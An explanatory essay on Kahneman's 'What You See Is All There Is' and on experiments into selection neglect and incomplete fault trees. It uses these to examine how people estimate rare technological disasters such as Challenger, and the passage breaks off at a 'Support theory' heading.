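# "What You See Is All There Is" and the judgement of low-probability technological catastrophe

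## What the phrase means and why rare disasters test it

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the name "What You See Is All There Is", or WYSIATI, to a common habit of judgement. People build a coherent story from the information in front of them and give little weight to the information they lack. Kahneman used the idea to explain many errors, including overconfidence. It is relevant to estimates of rare technological disasters because the people making them nearly always lack most of the relevant facts.

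The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986 is a well-documented case. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had damaged the rings on several earlier flights. In August 1985 managers from Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster motors, and from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center told NASA headquarters that the seals were a critical matter but that the shuttle was safe to fly. On the night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, the two organisations discussed whether cold made damage more likely. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later found that managers had compared only the flights on which damage had occurred. Those flights had launched at joint temperatures between 53 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit, with no visible pattern. Including the flights without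 damage, 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above had damaged rings, compared with all 4 flights at 63 degrees or below. Challenger launched in colder conditions than any shuttle before it, a joint in the right booster failed, and the seven people aboard died.

The missing flights were in NASA's own records, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought a launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts. But the accident is not a pure example of "what you see is all there is", because poor communication also contributed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could cost lives. Hindsight also makes the error look easier to avoid than it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), points out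 that preventing the accident would have meant attending to every warning that seemed as serious as the one about the O-rings.

### How a story becomes a confident belief

Kahneman calls fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. The labels are a teaching device. In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking* (2011), a talk he gave shortly before the book came out, he called the two systems "fictitious characters" and said he did not believe the brain contains any such interacting parts.

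The process starts with memory. A question brings some associated ideas to mind and leaves others dormant, and the dormant ones have no influence on what follows. Kahneman describes a woman called Mindik as intelligent and strong, and asks whether she will be a good leader. Most readers answer yes before they think to ask what else they would need to know about her, even though the next two adjectives might have been "corrupt" and "cruel".

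People then form the most coherent story they can from the ideas that do come to mind, without effort or intention. They resolve ambiguities in the process and don't notice that they made a choice. Readers who learn that Ann approached the bank picture a building with tellers, but if the previous sentence had put her on a river, they would have pictured a grassy slope. Doubt requires holding two incompatible readings in mind at once, which in Kahneman's scheme is work for System 2.

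The story's coherence produces the feeling of confidence, without any check on how much evidence there was or how good it was. A few facts can even feel more convincing than many, since fewer of them clash. Kahneman noticed this in his own marking. As a young professor he read each student's exam essays in a row, and was pleased that his marks for each student agreed so well. When he switched to marking every student's first essay before going on to the second, the same student often got a high mark and a low one, and he felt much less sure of his grades. He took the discomfort as a good sign, because the earlier agreement had come from letting the first essay influence how he read the next.

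An experiment by Amos Tversky, Kahneman's long-time collaborator, and two graduate students illustrates the same point. Participants read the background to a legal dispute and then heard from one side's lawyer or from both. The lawyers added only what a reader could have worked out from the background, and those who heard one lawyer knew they were hearing only one side. They still leaned towards that side, and were more confident than those who heard both.

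Deliberate thinking can interrupt the sequence. Someone buying a house, for example, may work through a list of questions and look for any missing information. But this takes effort, and people often accept the first story that comes to mind. Kahneman thinks this is usually reasonable, because the story tends to be close enough to the truth to act on. He considers it dangerous when the situation is unfamiliar, a mistake would be serious, and there is no time to find out more.

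### Three neighbouring ideas

WYSIATI overlaps with several better-known biases, and writers on risk sometimes use the names interchangeably. One is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, defined as judging how frequent or probable something is by the ease with which examples come to mind. Respondents in one well-known survey thought that tornadoes, which make the news, killed more people than asthma, which at the time caused 20 times as many deaths. Availability helps determine what a person sees, and WYSIATI is the failure to allow for the rest. But either can occur without the other. The Challenger managers did not have to recall anything, because the selective comparison was in front of them. And people who go by ease of recall sometimes disregard the evidence they have just produced. In a study that Kahneman describes, students with no family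 history of heart disease felt relatively safe after struggling to list eight of their own risky habits, because the difficulty influenced them more than the habits they had listed.

Confirmation bias is a tendency to seek or rely on evidence for a hypothesis one already holds. Peter Wason demonstrated it in 1960 by asking people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Most tested only sequences that fitted their first guess, such as 8-10-12, and 21% found the real rule, which was any three numbers in ascending order. WYSIATI can occur without a favoured hypothesis, because a person can weigh all the available evidence fairly and still forget how limited it is.

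Either habit can produce overconfidence, meaning that people's average confidence exceeds the share of questions they get right. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) tried to find out how much of it comes from neglecting what is missing. They gave 254 students general-knowledge questions with four possible answers. Students who simply answered were overconfident by 23.5 percentage points. A second group first wrote down two pieces of missing information that would have helped them choose, and their overconfidence was 15.5 points. A third group used the classic remedy for confirmation bias, writing down reasons why another answer might be right, and their overconfidence was 17.2 points. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by lowering confidence, while arguing for another answer left confidence unchanged but improved the answers.

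A further study with 250 adults gives stronger evidence, because Walters and colleagues drew its questions at random from a large pool. On topics where people were normally overconfident, listing unknowns reduced their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. It made no significant difference on topics where they were already well calibrated or too cautious, although the statistical evidence that the two kinds of topic differed was borderline. These results give reasonable support for treating neglect of the unknown as an error in its own right, but all of the evidence comes from quiz questions whose answers could be looked up.

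### What makes rare disasters a hard case

Nobody can look up the probability of a disaster that has not happened, and the past record, the usual substitute, is weak evidence when the event is rare. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. If the chance of disaster on each flight was *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights was (1 − *p*)^24, which is about 79% if *p* was 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000. A spotless record was therefore nearly as likely at the first level of risk as at the second, though the first is a thousand times higher. People tend to infer far more from such records than the evidence supports. Kahneman remarks that since the time of the pharaohs, societies have marked the highest flood they have seen and prepared for that one, apparently assuming that the river will never rise higher.

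The usual correction for a judgement that relies too heavily on the story at hand is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. People neglect base rates even when they know them. They guess that a meek and tidy man named Steve is a librarian, without considering that there are more male farmers than male librarians. With rare disasters, it is hard even to decide which cases are comparable. An engineer who wanted the base rate of O-ring damage in January 1986 could have counted all 24 flights and got 7 in 24, or about 29%. Counting only the cold flights would have given 4 in 4. No earlier flight had been as cold as the one planned, so there was no base rate for those conditions. When a technology has no record of its own, people have to use the record of something else, and much of their disagreement is about what the technology resembles.

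Feedback is also poor. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kahneman cited chess masters, experienced firefighters and ordinary drivers as people whose quick judgements are often good. They have all practised a great deal and quickly find out when they are wrong. Nobody gets that sort of practice at predicting the first disaster of its kind, and nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it. The feedback that does arrive can mislead. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette because managers took a shuttle's safe return with eroded O-rings as a reason to relax their standards a little for the next flight.

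Walters and colleagues sort facts that nobody has observed by what it would take to notice them. Their example is an analyst who must judge whether a country has nuclear weapons. If she asks whether it has enriched uranium and realises that she cannot tell, that is a known unknown. If she understands why uranium matters but has not thought of it, a prompt to consider what is missing may be enough. The prompt will not help a novice who has never heard that such weapons need enriched uranium, because someone would have to teach him that first. Experts on a new technology may likewise lack the knowledge to think of some of the ways it can fail and some of the things that will keep it safe.

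Risk analysts call this kind of ignorance epistemic uncertainty. It comes from lack of knowledge, and more study can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation, which would remain however much one learned about the process. The O-rings involved both. Three of the 20 warmer flights came back with damaged rings, and as far as anyone could tell beforehand, which three was a matter of chance. By contrast, the properties of the rubber and the joint already determined how the rings would behave in flight below 53 degrees, but no one had flown in such cold to find out. WYSIATI is above all a failure to register epistemic uncertainty, because people cannot allow for a gap in their knowledge that they have not noticed.

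### Why the bias has no fixed direction

Overlooking information can make an estimate of disaster either too low or too high. Suppose an analyst identifies one way for a plant to fail and gives it a 10% chance. If she has overlooked a second, independent way that is just as likely, the true figure is 19%. If instead she has overlooked a safety valve that stops nine in ten of these failures, the true figure is 1%. She made the same mistake in both cases, but whether her estimate was too low or too high depends on a fact she didn't know.

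History supplies examples of each. The missing flights made Challenger look safer than it was. Walters and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, the American judgement before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his weapons of mass destruction. Most American observers did not know why he refused to cooperate with inspectors, and hidden weapons were a coherent explanation. It emerged later that he feared a coup or a Shiite rebellion more than an American invasion, and wanted his enemies to believe that he might have such weapons. Political motives surely also played a part, so the episode illustrates the mechanism better than it proves it. Laboratory evidence is cleaner. In *What You See Is All There Is*, an experiment by Enke (2020), people's final estimates were too high or too low depending on the first number they happened to see.

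The wording of a question can also determine whether people overestimate or underestimate a risk. When Kahneman asks for the probability of a tsunami striking California within thirty years, readers picture tsunamis, and he expects their estimates to be too high. The psychologist Craig Fox found an extreme form of this among basketball fans. He asked them for the chance that each of eight teams would win a championship, one team at a time, and their answers added up to 240%. The fans could easily imagine each team winning, but had only a vague picture of one of the others winning instead. When the question is whether a project will go to plan, success is easier to picture than failure, so people underrate the chance of trouble. Personal experience has a similar effect. In experiments where people learn the odds by trying an option many times, they commonly give rare outcomes too little weight,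 often because they have never encountered one. Kahneman concludes that people either ignore small risks or give them far too much weight, with "nothing in between".

A person who knows about the bias can correct for it on quiz questions by being less sure, because those questions have an obvious default. With two possible answers, someone who knows nothing should say 50%, and Walters and colleagues predict that people who appreciate how much they are missing will move towards such a figure. A rare disaster has no obvious default. If the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", moving towards an even split would greatly inflate a one-in-a-thousand risk. If the future is divided into ten outcomes, only one of them catastrophic, the same approach leads to 10%. Knowing that one is ignorant is a good reason to take a wider range of probabilities seriously, but a person needs some idea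 of what is missing to move the estimate itself up or down.

Disputes about the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) depend on what each side thinks is missing from the evidence. Observers who give an AI catastrophe a substantial probability tend to think the missing facts are mostly ways for things to go wrong. Those who give it a very small probability tend to think the alarming scenarios leave out the obstacles and safeguards that would stop them.

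## How people judge from evidence selected for them

Evidence about the dangers of a technology usually reaches people through a filter. Companies publicise their successes, friends share articles they agree with, and reporters cover accidents far more than uneventful days. Economists use the term "selection neglect" for treating such a filtered sample as representative. Researchers have studied this error using small problems with known answers, controlling exactly what each participant saw.

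### Hearing half of an argument

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) reports the experiments with one-sided legal arguments mentioned earlier. In one case, a union representative, David Thornton, sued a drugstore for false arrest. For three years he had talked to employees on the shop floor. One day the manager told him to use a back room, which the union contract allowed the store to require, and had him handcuffed when he refused. Thornton's side called this harassment, and the store's side pointed to the contract.

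Students then predicted how many of 20 jurors, all of whom had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Across six cases, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who had read both predicted 11.3. Students who had read one side also gave narrower ranges, 10.4 votes wide compared with 11.1 for those who had read both. This difference in confidence was statistically reliable but small.

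One-sided evidence reliably shifted people's estimates, but it did not always make them less accurate. Students who had seen only the plaintiff's side missed the true share of votes by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for those who had seen both sides and 18 for those who had seen only the defendant's. Even students who had seen both sides tended to overestimate the plaintiff's support, and seeing only the defendant's side happened to offset that error. When Brenner and colleagues repeated the experiment with actors arguing two of the cases on video, the bias was larger, with the two one-sided groups' estimates differing by nearly five votes, but the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

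A final experiment tested a simple remedy. Before predicting the vote, half of the participants rated whether the arguments they had not seen would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had. This shrank the gap between the predictions of people who had seen opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. These participants rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, so they had not dismissed the other side. Apparently they hadn't considered it until someone asked. Most of them also said they would be more confident after seeing both sides, though in the earlier experiments people who saw both were less confident.

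Everyone in these experiments knew that half the argument was missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied people who were given no such warning. They asked 1,261 Americans to read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side.

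People with half the arguments rated their information as just as adequate as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. But about 88% of those who had read the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read the case for staying separate. People with half the arguments were also more confident than the control group, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.

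Gehlbach and colleagues raise the objection that these readers had no way of knowing anything was missing. The objection has some force, but an article that gives three arguments for one side of a difficult choice and none for the other should make a reader a little suspicious. The follow-up, in which some participants read the arguments they had missed, was more encouraging. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that these participants would keep their original recommendations, and about two-thirds did. But enough switched that overall support for merging was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. The school was fictional, and people with strong existing opinions might be harder to persuade.

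### Six numbers and a known filter

Legal arguments have no exact correct interpretation, so it is hard to say how far a reader who has seen only one side should adjust. Enke designed a task in which simple arithmetic gives the right adjustment. A computer draws six numbers at random, with replacement, from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The participant estimates their average and earns more for a closer answer.

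The participant first sees one of the six numbers and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. Almost everyone guesses in line with that number, choosing "above" after a 150, for example. A computer then reveals more of the numbers, chosen according to that guess. If the guess was "above", it shows every remaining number over 100. If there are fewer than three of these, it also shows randomly chosen numbers from below 100 to bring the total to three. After a guess of "below", it does the reverse. The participant then gives a final estimate.

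The instructions explained this filter, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. The 74 people in the Selected group saw only the numbers that passed the filter. The 38 people in the Control group saw the same numbers plus a stand-in for each hidden one, which was 70 if the hidden number was below 100 and 130 if it was above. These stand-ins are the averages of the three low and the three high values. People in the Selected group could work them out from the rules, so both groups had the same information, but only the Control group had all of it on the screen.

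Suppose that *N* numbers are visible and that they add up to *S*. Let *E* be the expected value of each hidden number, which is 70 after a guess of "above" and 130 after a guess of "below". The correct (Bayesian) estimate counts all six numbers:

correct estimate = [*S* + (6 − *N*) × *E*] / 6

A person who completely ignores the hidden numbers averages the visible ones:

neglect estimate = *S* / *N*

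In the second task the first number was 150, and the filter then revealed 110, 150 and 110. These four visible numbers total 520 and average 130. The other two numbers were hidden, and after a guess of "above" both had to be low. Counting each as 70 gives (520 + 140) / 6, or 110. The hidden numbers were 50 and 90, so the true average was also 110. The median answer was 110 in the Control group and 120 in the Selected group.

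In all eight tasks, the Selected group's average answer lay further towards the neglect estimate than the Control group's. This error reduced their expected earnings to €6.33, compared with €10.32 in the Control group.

### Who corrected for the filter, and what helped

Enke scored each answer by its position between the two estimates, with 0 for the correct estimate and 1 for complete neglect, and then found the score that best fitted each person. These scores peaked at 0 and 1, so the median answer of 120, halfway between the two estimates, doesn't show that the typical person made half the necessary correction. Of the 224 people in the Selected group and two variants of it, roughly a third corrected for the filter more or less fully, and 51 ignored the hidden numbers almost completely.

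Most of the rest were inconsistent from one task to the next. Only 53% of participants gave at least three answers out of eight that fitted a single rule, and 87% of those either corrected fully or did not correct at all. Hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. The inconsistent participants still tended towards neglect, with a typical score of 0.35 to 0.40. Many of the participants in the study saw past the evidence in front of them without any help, so it would be wrong to conclude that people in general cannot.

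People do not seem to make these errors because they can't do the sums. When Enke directly asked people for the expected average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Another possibility is that people remembered the hidden numbers but forgot that the filter made them unusual, and so counted each one as 100, the average of all six possible values. In the second task, their answer would then be exactly 120.

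Enke tested that explanation by replacing the biased filter with random selection. Participants estimated the average of eight numbers after seeing four of them. They should now have counted each hidden number as 100, so if the visible numbers averaged 130, the correct estimate was 115. Many people still answered with the average of the visible numbers, and the spread of scores was statistically indistinguishable from that in the Selected group. This is good evidence that they often did not think about the hidden numbers at all.

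One group of 75 people first did six practice tasks. After every two, they learned the true averages and what their estimates would have earned, but they then neglected the hidden numbers as much as people without the practice. In earlier experiments of the same kind, Enke had shown participants the estimates of two other people who had received the same information. Participants mostly kept their own answers, even when the others disagreed.

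Making the arithmetic easier reduced neglect. Two further versions differed only in the visible numbers. In both, every hidden number was a 70 whenever the first number was high, so allowing for the filter was equally easy. In one task, people in the complex version saw 150, 104, 148 and 114, and people in the simple version saw 130 four times. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower in the simple version, on the scale from 0 to 1. It fell by a similar amount when the average covered two numbers instead of six. People in the complex version spent longer on the problem and still did worse, presumably because the sums took up the attention they needed to notice what was missing.

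An on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers that the source did not show also helped, removing about half of the neglect overall. The group that saw the hint had a median score of 0.10 and a mean of 0.30, while a comparison group without it had a median and a mean of 0.50. Some participants presumably remembered the hidden numbers but still did not know how to allow for them.

### When nobody explains the filter

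Enke's participants knew exactly how the filter worked, which people judging a real technology seldom do. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) tested how much this knowledge matters. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red and the rest blue, with each mix equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, returning each to the urn before drawing the next. It showed the participant every red ball it drew but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The participant then guessed which of the three mixes the urn held.

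This filter hides most of the blue balls. An urn with 40 red balls yields an average of two red and three blue balls per round, but the participant sees all the red balls and an average of only 0.3 blue ones, so about 87% of the visible balls are red. Even with only 10 red balls in the urn, slightly more than half of the visible balls will be red on average. A person who takes the visible balls at face value will often choose the urn with 60 red balls.

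Each of the three groups had 62 people. The first group knew the exact rule the computer used to choose which balls to show, and their guesses showed no overall bias. They picked the reddest urn 31% of the time, close to the one-third expected by chance. The second group knew they were seeing only some of the five balls, but not how the computer chose them. They picked the reddest urn 53% of the time. The third group did not know any balls were missing and picked it 57% of the time, which was not significantly different from the second group.

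Like the first group, Enke's participants knew the rule, but many of them ignored it. The first group probably did better because the selection was easier to correct for in the urn problem. Someone who saw two red balls and nothing else could deduce that the other three were blue, without estimating anything.

The second group's failure is more relevant to disasters, where people often know that the record is incomplete but not how it was selected. Enke's hint helped people who could calculate what was missing once they thought of it. The second group knew from the start that something was missing, but had no rule for calculating it. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that some of them noticed the problem and ignored it because they did not know what to do about it. If so, warning people that their evidence is selected will not be enough unless they also learn something about how it was selected.

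The missing information did not make these participants less sure. All three groups were about equally confident, and confidence tended to rise over the rounds even though the samples were becoming steadily less plausible. Participants knew that no urn was more than 60% red, but many saw mostly red balls round after round. People who had studied more statistics were as likely as anyone else to overestimate. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning followed the visible balls more consistently, which made their estimates less accurate when they did not know the rule.

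This is less clearly an error than what people did in Enke's task. Without knowing the rule, people have no single right way to correct for it, and someone who believes the visible balls are a fair sample is reasoning correctly from a false assumption. Their rising confidence is harder to defend, given how unlikely the samples had become. The experiment also did not involve rare events, since even the urn with the smallest share of red balls had one in ten.

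### Learning only from the projects that went ahead

Other people's decisions sometimes filter the evidence. An investor can study the results of projects that somebody chose to fund, but rejected projects leave no results. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) recreated this situation with dice. Each project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to 22 or more. Investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so a project was worth funding if its chance of success was above about 29%. Each investor saw only one of the three dice before deciding. To maximise average earnings, an investor should have invested only when that die showed a 9 or a 10.

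The 192 participants knew these rules, so they didn't need past results. They still saw a table of how often past projects had succeeded for each value of their own die. In the main version, the table covered only projects that other members of their group had funded, and those members had each seen a different die.

The table could be badly misleading. If an investor's die shows a 6, the project succeeds only if the other two dice add up to at least 16. This happens 15% of the time, so the investment is poor. But if another member of the group invests only when his own die shows 6 or more, half of all projects disappear from the table, and all of those would have failed. The recorded success rate for a 6 is therefore 30%, just enough to make the investment look worthwhile.

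People who saw only funded projects invested too readily. In the last five rounds they were willing to invest on 36% of the possible die values, compared with 28% for a control group whose table covered every project. Both figures are above the ideal 20%, and Barron and colleagues suggest that people may like investing for its own sake. The measure of selection neglect is therefore the difference between the groups, which was real but moderate.

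The figure rose to 42% when a computer that could see all three dice replaced one member of each group. The computer funded only successes, which made the record look even better. Barron and colleagues describe this as a harmful side effect of one person's skill on everyone who learns from the results. Dangerous technologies could pose a similar problem. The better regulators are at stopping unsafe projects, the safer the approved ones will look, and the less people can learn from their record about a project that nobody has checked.

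The bias disappeared when everyone in a group saw the same die. The other investors had then accepted or rejected each project using the same number that the participant saw, so the recorded results for projects with a 6 were typical of all projects with a 6. Selected results mislead people most when those who selected them knew something that the person reading them does not.

A second experiment compared each person's investments with their choices in lotteries that had stated odds, to separate mistaken beliefs from a liking for risk. The great majority of participants failed to allow fully for the selection. They did worse than Enke's participants, but working out the odds from three dice is much harder than filling in a couple of missing numbers, and people did better when Barron and colleagues simplified the problem. Expertise may not help much. In a 2009 study by Jonathan Koehler and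 Molly Mercer, which Barron and colleagues cite, companies advertised only their best-performing mutual funds, and neither novice nor expert investors allowed for the selection.

### Listing what one does not know

Enke used a hint to tell people what they were overlooking. Outside the laboratory, often nobody could write such a hint, so people have to supply their own. Walters and colleagues therefore tried having people list what they didn't know, as a remedy for overconfidence.

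Before the remedy was tested, 134 students answered quiz questions without it, listed the reasons for their confidence, and later rated how far each reason concerned something known or unknown. Most had listed mainly known facts. Those who had thought more about unknowns were less overconfident, even though they got about as many answers right. This was only a correlation, and students who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention what they did not know.

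The experiment with randomly drawn questions gives better evidence of cause. Among people who listed unknowns, average confidence fell from 67.8% to 62.8%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 62%. Overconfidence therefore fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Arguing for the other answer reduced it only from 4.5 points to 3.4. The difference between the two remedies was not statistically significant, so the evidence that listing unknowns works is stronger than the evidence that it beats arguing for the other answer. Everyone also answered the ordinary questions first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the improvement.

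Walters and colleagues suggest using both methods. They think a concrete counterargument may work better for persuading someone else, because an unknown that occurs to one person may mean nothing to another. Neither method indicates whether to raise or lower an estimate of a rare event. The rating exercise in the legal experiment was more useful for this, because people had to consider how strong the missing evidence was likely to be and which side it favoured.

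### Whether it is a mistake to average what one sees

Some psychologists think that experiments like these make people look less rational than they are. Klaus Fiedler and Peter Juslin describe people as "naive intuitive statisticians", who are fairly good at summarising the information they have but naively assume that it is a fair sample. Enke draws on this account to explain his own results. When the sample is fair, averaging it is an excellent method, because the average of a random sample is easy to work out and is not systematically too high or too low.

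Enke's results fit this description well. In the Control group, where all the relevant numbers were on the screen, 80% of people followed the correct rule. They could average, and the Selected group went wrong because many of them averaged an unfair sample. Even the version with four randomly chosen numbers is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it looks. Averaging the visible numbers was a mistake there only because participants knew the exact range from which the computer drew the hidden ones, and people seldom know this in real life.

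The objection is therefore a good argument against the claim that relying on visible evidence is always irrational. It is a much weaker defence of relying on that evidence to judge disasters, because the available evidence is so rarely a fair sample. Taking an average is safe for an engineer with a complete set of inspection records, but not for someone who relies on news reports of accidents or a company's list of successful tests.

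Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues made a related criticism of research on overconfidence. People often rely on rules of thumb that work in everyday life, such as guessing that the city with the more famous football team is larger. If researchers select quiz questions on which these rules fail, people will look overconfident because the questions are unrepresentative.

Walters and colleagues designed their last experiment partly to meet this concern, drawing questions at random from a pool of 778,169. Overconfidence without any remedy was about 5 points, compared with 23.5 points in their earlier experiment with chosen questions. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in their participants and in the number of possible answers, but the choice of questions may well account for much of the gap. It cannot explain all the overconfidence, because people were still significantly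 overconfident on four of the nine topics, including the calories in food and which of two presidents was elected first. Trick questions cannot explain Enke's results either, because his Control group faced the same numbers and answered correctly.

### Replication problems in Kahneman's book

Another objection is that other researchers have repeated several of the studies described in Kahneman's book and not found the same effects. The best-known failures involve priming, the idea that a subtle cue can change people's behaviour without their noticing. In one study, students who had worked with words related to old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. A Belgian team repeated it with automatic timing in 2012 and found no effect. Kahneman had told his readers that they had no choice but to accept the main conclusions of priming research. In 2017 he acknowledged that he had put too much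 faith in studies with too few participants.

Ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that exertion uses up, has also replicated poorly. Kahneman used it to help explain why tired people accept their first impressions, but in 2016 a joint test by more than twenty laboratories found an effect close to zero. The book also reports that students made fewer mistakes on a set of trick problems when the text was hard to read, supposedly because the effort prompted them to think carefully. Later experiments with thousands of people found no such benefit.

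These failures weaken Kahneman's broader picture of System 1 as a hidden influence that responds to the faintest cues, and they remove some of his evidence about when people question a first impression. They do not undermine the finding that people neglect missing evidence, which rests on different experiments. Enke's participants had explicit rules and a financial reason to answer correctly, and they were not reacting to cues they had failed to notice. His result about complicated sums does not depend on ego depletion either, because the participants were busy with the current problem, not worn out by an earlier one.

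The studies of selected evidence also have a better replication record. Enke found the same pattern in an earlier series of experiments and again in a new group of 75 people. López-Pérez and colleagues and Barron and colleagues found selection neglect with different tasks, in Spain and Germany. Gehlbach and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, got similar results in two studies, and reported the prediction that failed. The legal experiments are older and rely on American students, but Brenner and colleagues found each time they tested it that people leaned towards the side they had heard. Their finding that people who read only one side are more confident is less secure, because the differences were small. Gehlbach and colleagues also found greater confidence among people given half the arguments, but in the urn experiment people who did not know about the filter were only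 as confident as those who did.

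## How people judge from an incomplete list of causes

Engineers often have too few past failures to calculate a failure rate, so they list every cause they can think of and estimate how likely each one is. A cause missing from the list gets no estimate of its own and is at best included in a leftover category such as "all other problems". Psychologists have tested how well people use that category by deleting causes from a list and checking whether people increase its share by the right amount.

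### How a fault tree works

The list often takes the form of a fault tree, a diagram with a failure at the top and the events that could cause it below. The analyst then adds the causes of those events, and so on down to simple faults whose probability someone can estimate. Symbols called gates show how the causes combine. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together.

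Suppose a tank has a valve with a 1% chance of sticking and an alarm with an independent 2% chance of failing. If a spill requires both faults, its probability is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. If either fault alone can cause a spill, the probability is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The American nuclear regulator issued a handbook on them in 1981. NASA had relied on less quantitative methods but began to use fault trees more after the Challenger accident, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

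A fault tree can be incomplete even when its arithmetic is correct. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that someone has to decide, by educated intuition, which branches to draw and how much each one matters. Leaving out a cause under an OR gate makes the calculated risk too low, but leaving out one under an AND gate, such as the failure of a backup pump, makes it too high.

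### The car that would not start

In 1978 the same three psychologists published an experiment in which they gave 93 people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Most of these listed particular faults underneath. A seventh branch was labelled only "all other problems". For every 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, participants estimated how many delays were due to each branch.

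Two smaller groups of students saw shortened diagrams with three named branches instead of six. One group of 29 saw a diagram without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and the other group of 26 saw one without the battery, fuel system and engine branches. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

People who saw the full diagram attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". Removing the first three branches from the diagram does not make those causes any rarer, so students who saw the shorter version should have attributed the total, 46.8%, to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.0%. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed, including the battery, whose share rose from 26% to 43%.

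Slovic and his colleagues repeated the task with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full diagram and 16 saw the one without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. The table gives the share for "all other problems" in each comparison. Its last column shows what people would have answered if they had forgotten the missing branches entirely and kept everything else in proportion.

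| Group and missing branches | Full diagram | Shortened diagram | Share required by full sensitivity | Share if people forgot the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

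The students who lacked the ignition branch answered almost as if ignition faults, starter faults and vandalism did not exist. The mechanics did a little better than Slovic and colleagues suggest in describing them as almost as insensitive as lay people. On the same shortened diagram, the mechanics' answers were about a third of the way from forgetting the missing branches to allowing for them fully, compared with about 4% for the students. With so few mechanics, part of that difference could easily be chance.

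The required shares come from other people's answers, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but not which diagram led to more accurate answers. People who saw the full diagram may also have given too small a share to its "other" category.

A second study again found that leaving causes out of the diagram changed how participants divided up the risk. It also found an effect more relevant to disasters, as participants with a shortened diagram gave lower estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start than those with the full one.

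### Why "all other problems" stays too small

The simplest explanation is that people don't think of the missing causes, which is the availability heuristic applied to categories. The word "battery" brings battery faults to mind, while the phrase "all other problems" brings very little to mind.

But the students might have been more reasonable than that. They may have made "other" small because they assumed that a knowledgeable author had included every important cause in the chart, and so inferred that anything left out must be rare. Alternatively, the categories may have been ambiguous. Someone who remembers that a cable can corrode might count this as an electrical fault when the chart has a branch for those, and as a battery fault, rather than "other", when it does not.

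Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the credibility of the story accompanying the fault tree. They also had people come up with causes, to measure what came to mind, and sort causes into categories, to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the tree's designer could not write clearly separate categories. Participants had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the shortfall to credibility.

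That result counts against the most charitable reading of the car experiment, at least for charts like these. It also means the shortfall overstates how much people forget, because some causes that seemed to be missing had only moved to another branch.

People may underrate "other" because they forget what belongs in it, but having them list more causes can make them underrate it further. In one of the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. The longer list was harder to produce, and those who wrote it apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few other problems. The students in Kahneman's heart disease example made the same kind of inference about their risky habits.

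### Support theory

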